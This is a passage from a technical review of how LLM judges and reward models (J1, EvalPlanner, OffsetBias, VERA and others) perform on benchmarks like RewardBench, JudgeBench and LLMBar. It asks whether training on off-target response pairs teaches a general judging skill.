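J1's gain of 0.4 points on human votes is too small to mean much, since each score has a sampling error of about half a point. Human votes are also hard to predict. The best score Whitehouse and colleagues list for any model is 68.3%.

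J1 gained 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, but that gain cannot be attributed to the off-target pairs. The largest gain, from 73.1% to 86.0%, was on MATH, the collection of competition problems that also supplied J1's mathematics pairs. The off-target pairs overlap with Chat Hard in a similar way. J1 gained 5.0 points on questions from IFEval, which tests whether responses follow checkable instructions.

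The reasoning model also gained 5.4 points on PPE Correctness and 11.3 on RM-Bench. A developer can therefore get most of J1's improvement on these two tests without preference pairs. J1's gain on RM-Bench may also be smaller than it looks, because the seed model's score may come from a stricter measure than J1's. Both papers report the seed model's score as 69.5, but Whitehouse and colleagues say that they tested each pair in one random order, while Saha and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders.

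Long reasoning on its own barely helped on FollowBenchEval and lowered the score on JudgeBench, while both trained judges improved substantially on these tests. The 17-point gain on FollowBenchEval is the best evidence that training on these data can teach a judge to check whether an answer does what was requested. But J1 also trained on mathematics pairs, and reinforcement learning changed how it reasoned. Saha and colleagues ran their ablations only on RewardBench, and the J1 experiments vary the rewards, prompts and output format but not the data. Measuring what the off-target pairs contributed would require training J1 without them and testing it on FollowBenchEval.

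The comparison between J1 and EvalPlanner is clearer because both used the same data. J1's reinforcement learning led to scores 3.4 points higher than EvalPlanner's on JudgeBench and 3.9 points higher on FollowBenchEval, but it gave no advantage on RewardBench at this model size.

Part of the improvement on JudgeBench may come from judging more consistently rather than finding more mistakes. The 8B version of J1 raised position-consistent accuracy from 32.3% to 42.0%, but its accuracy averaged over the two response orders rose only from about 55% to 57%. A version that scored one response at a time reached 57.7%, close to the 70B judge's 60.0%, although its seed model also started higher, at 46.3%.

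RewardBench can also be misleading about which judge is better overall. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored lower than J1 on RewardBench (90.6 against 93.3) but higher on all five tests in the table. J1's advantage on RewardBench was in categories such as Chat Hard and Safety. The 8B EvalPlanner scored 13.5 points higher than its seed on RewardBench and about 15 points higher on FollowBenchEval, but slightly lower on both parts of PPE and on JudgeBench.

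### A general habit or one pattern of error

Two of the 2024 experiments at Meta suggest that the judge learned more than how to recognize off-target responses. Training on altered coding instructions should also teach that skill, but it did not raise the Chat Hard score. Training on HelpSteer2's human labels raised the score about as much in one round as training on altered reasoning instructions did, even though HelpSteer2's rejected responses attempt the right request.

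Other results favor the narrower explanation. When Park and colleagues removed the off-target pairs from OffsetBias, accuracy fell sharply on LLMBar but barely changed on two other tests. Liu and colleagues independently tested the finished OffsetBias judge. The table compares its accuracy with its 8B seed model's and a much larger model's from the same family. InstruSum, in the last column, contains pairs of summaries written to a user's specific requirements.

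| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial | LLMBar, natural | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 61.7 |
| OffsetBias judge, 8B | 79.9 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.7 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 78.6 |

The OffsetBias judge improved on everything, but by far the most on adversarial pairs. It beat the 70B model by seven points on those pairs but trailed it by almost four on InstruSum. InstruSum also tests instruction following, so a judge that had learned to check requests in general should have kept its lead there. The comparison reflects all of the judge's training, and off-target pairs made up only about 1% of that.

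Judge training does not always help with adversarial pairs. Prometheus 2, a judge trained on other data, scored 37.3% on them, while the model it started from scored 58.9%. Prometheus 2 did improve on natural pairs and on MT-Bench.

Detecting an off-target response and checking a detailed constraint also appear to be separate skills. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests the first in its Focus part and the second in its Precise IF part. In Precise IF, the rejected responses break an added constraint, such as answering without the letter u. Guessing would score 25% on each part in the table.

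| Model | Focus | Precise IF | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 45.0 | 63.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 54.4 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B almost never prefers an off-target response but usually misses a broken constraint, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse on Focus and much better on the other two parts. These models learned from many kinds of data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training on altered instructions.

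Even the two kinds of off-target pair in LLMBar can require different abilities. Lambert and colleagues (2024) found that the chat model Tülu 2 13B got 71.6% of the Neighbor pairs right but only 25.0% of the GPTInst pairs. The reward model Starling-RM-34B got only 31.3% of the Neighbor pairs and 39.1% of the GPTInst pairs right, although it was among the five best open models on RewardBench as a whole.

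The Self-Taught Evaluator's results fit an explanation between the two. The evaluator seems to have learned to give style less weight and to prefer whichever response is closer to the request, which helps on RM-Bench and HelpSteer2 as well as on Chat Hard. It did not learn to go through a list of constraints or to find mistakes in an answer to the right question. J1 and EvalPlanner are better at both, but their training also included other pairs and methods.

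Detecting off-target responses may matter less than other skills for some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on tests that included mathematics, code and factual questions. Overall RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but Focus scores predicted them less well. The researchers note that none of these tests directly measures the skill Focus tests. All 16 responses also came from one model answering the actual prompt, so probably few were off-target. A judge of responses to long or ambiguous requests might need the skill more often.

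### Where current models stand on off-target pairs

Leading models now get most off-target pairs right without special training. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, about 71% of which come from the Neighbor and GPTInst groups. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 88.6%, GPT-4o 84.5% and Llama-3.1-405B 83.1%. The best possible score is probably around 95%, the rate at which people agreed with each other on a sample of these pairs.

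Models from 2025 also do well on Focus, though Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best specialized reward models are so close to a perfect score that Focus can no longer distinguish among them. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall RewardBench score is high enough that the model must have gotten most of the Chat Hard pairs right, but we can't tell from that score how it did on the Neighbor pairs.

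Small judges are still much weaker, and they can also be improved by methods other than altered instructions. The 2026 study *VERA* trained Qwen3 judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its method uses a judge's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right, then puts more weight on correcting the wrong verdicts with the lowest estimates. It also repeats examples on which the estimate was far off.

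The new method raised the 14B judge's score on LLMBar's adversarial pairs by 15 points, while ordinary DPO on the same votes raised it by only two. On JudgeBench, the score rose only from 60.2% to 62.1% with the new method. As with the Self-Taught Evaluator, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers that look good, but only slightly better at finding mistakes in difficult answers.
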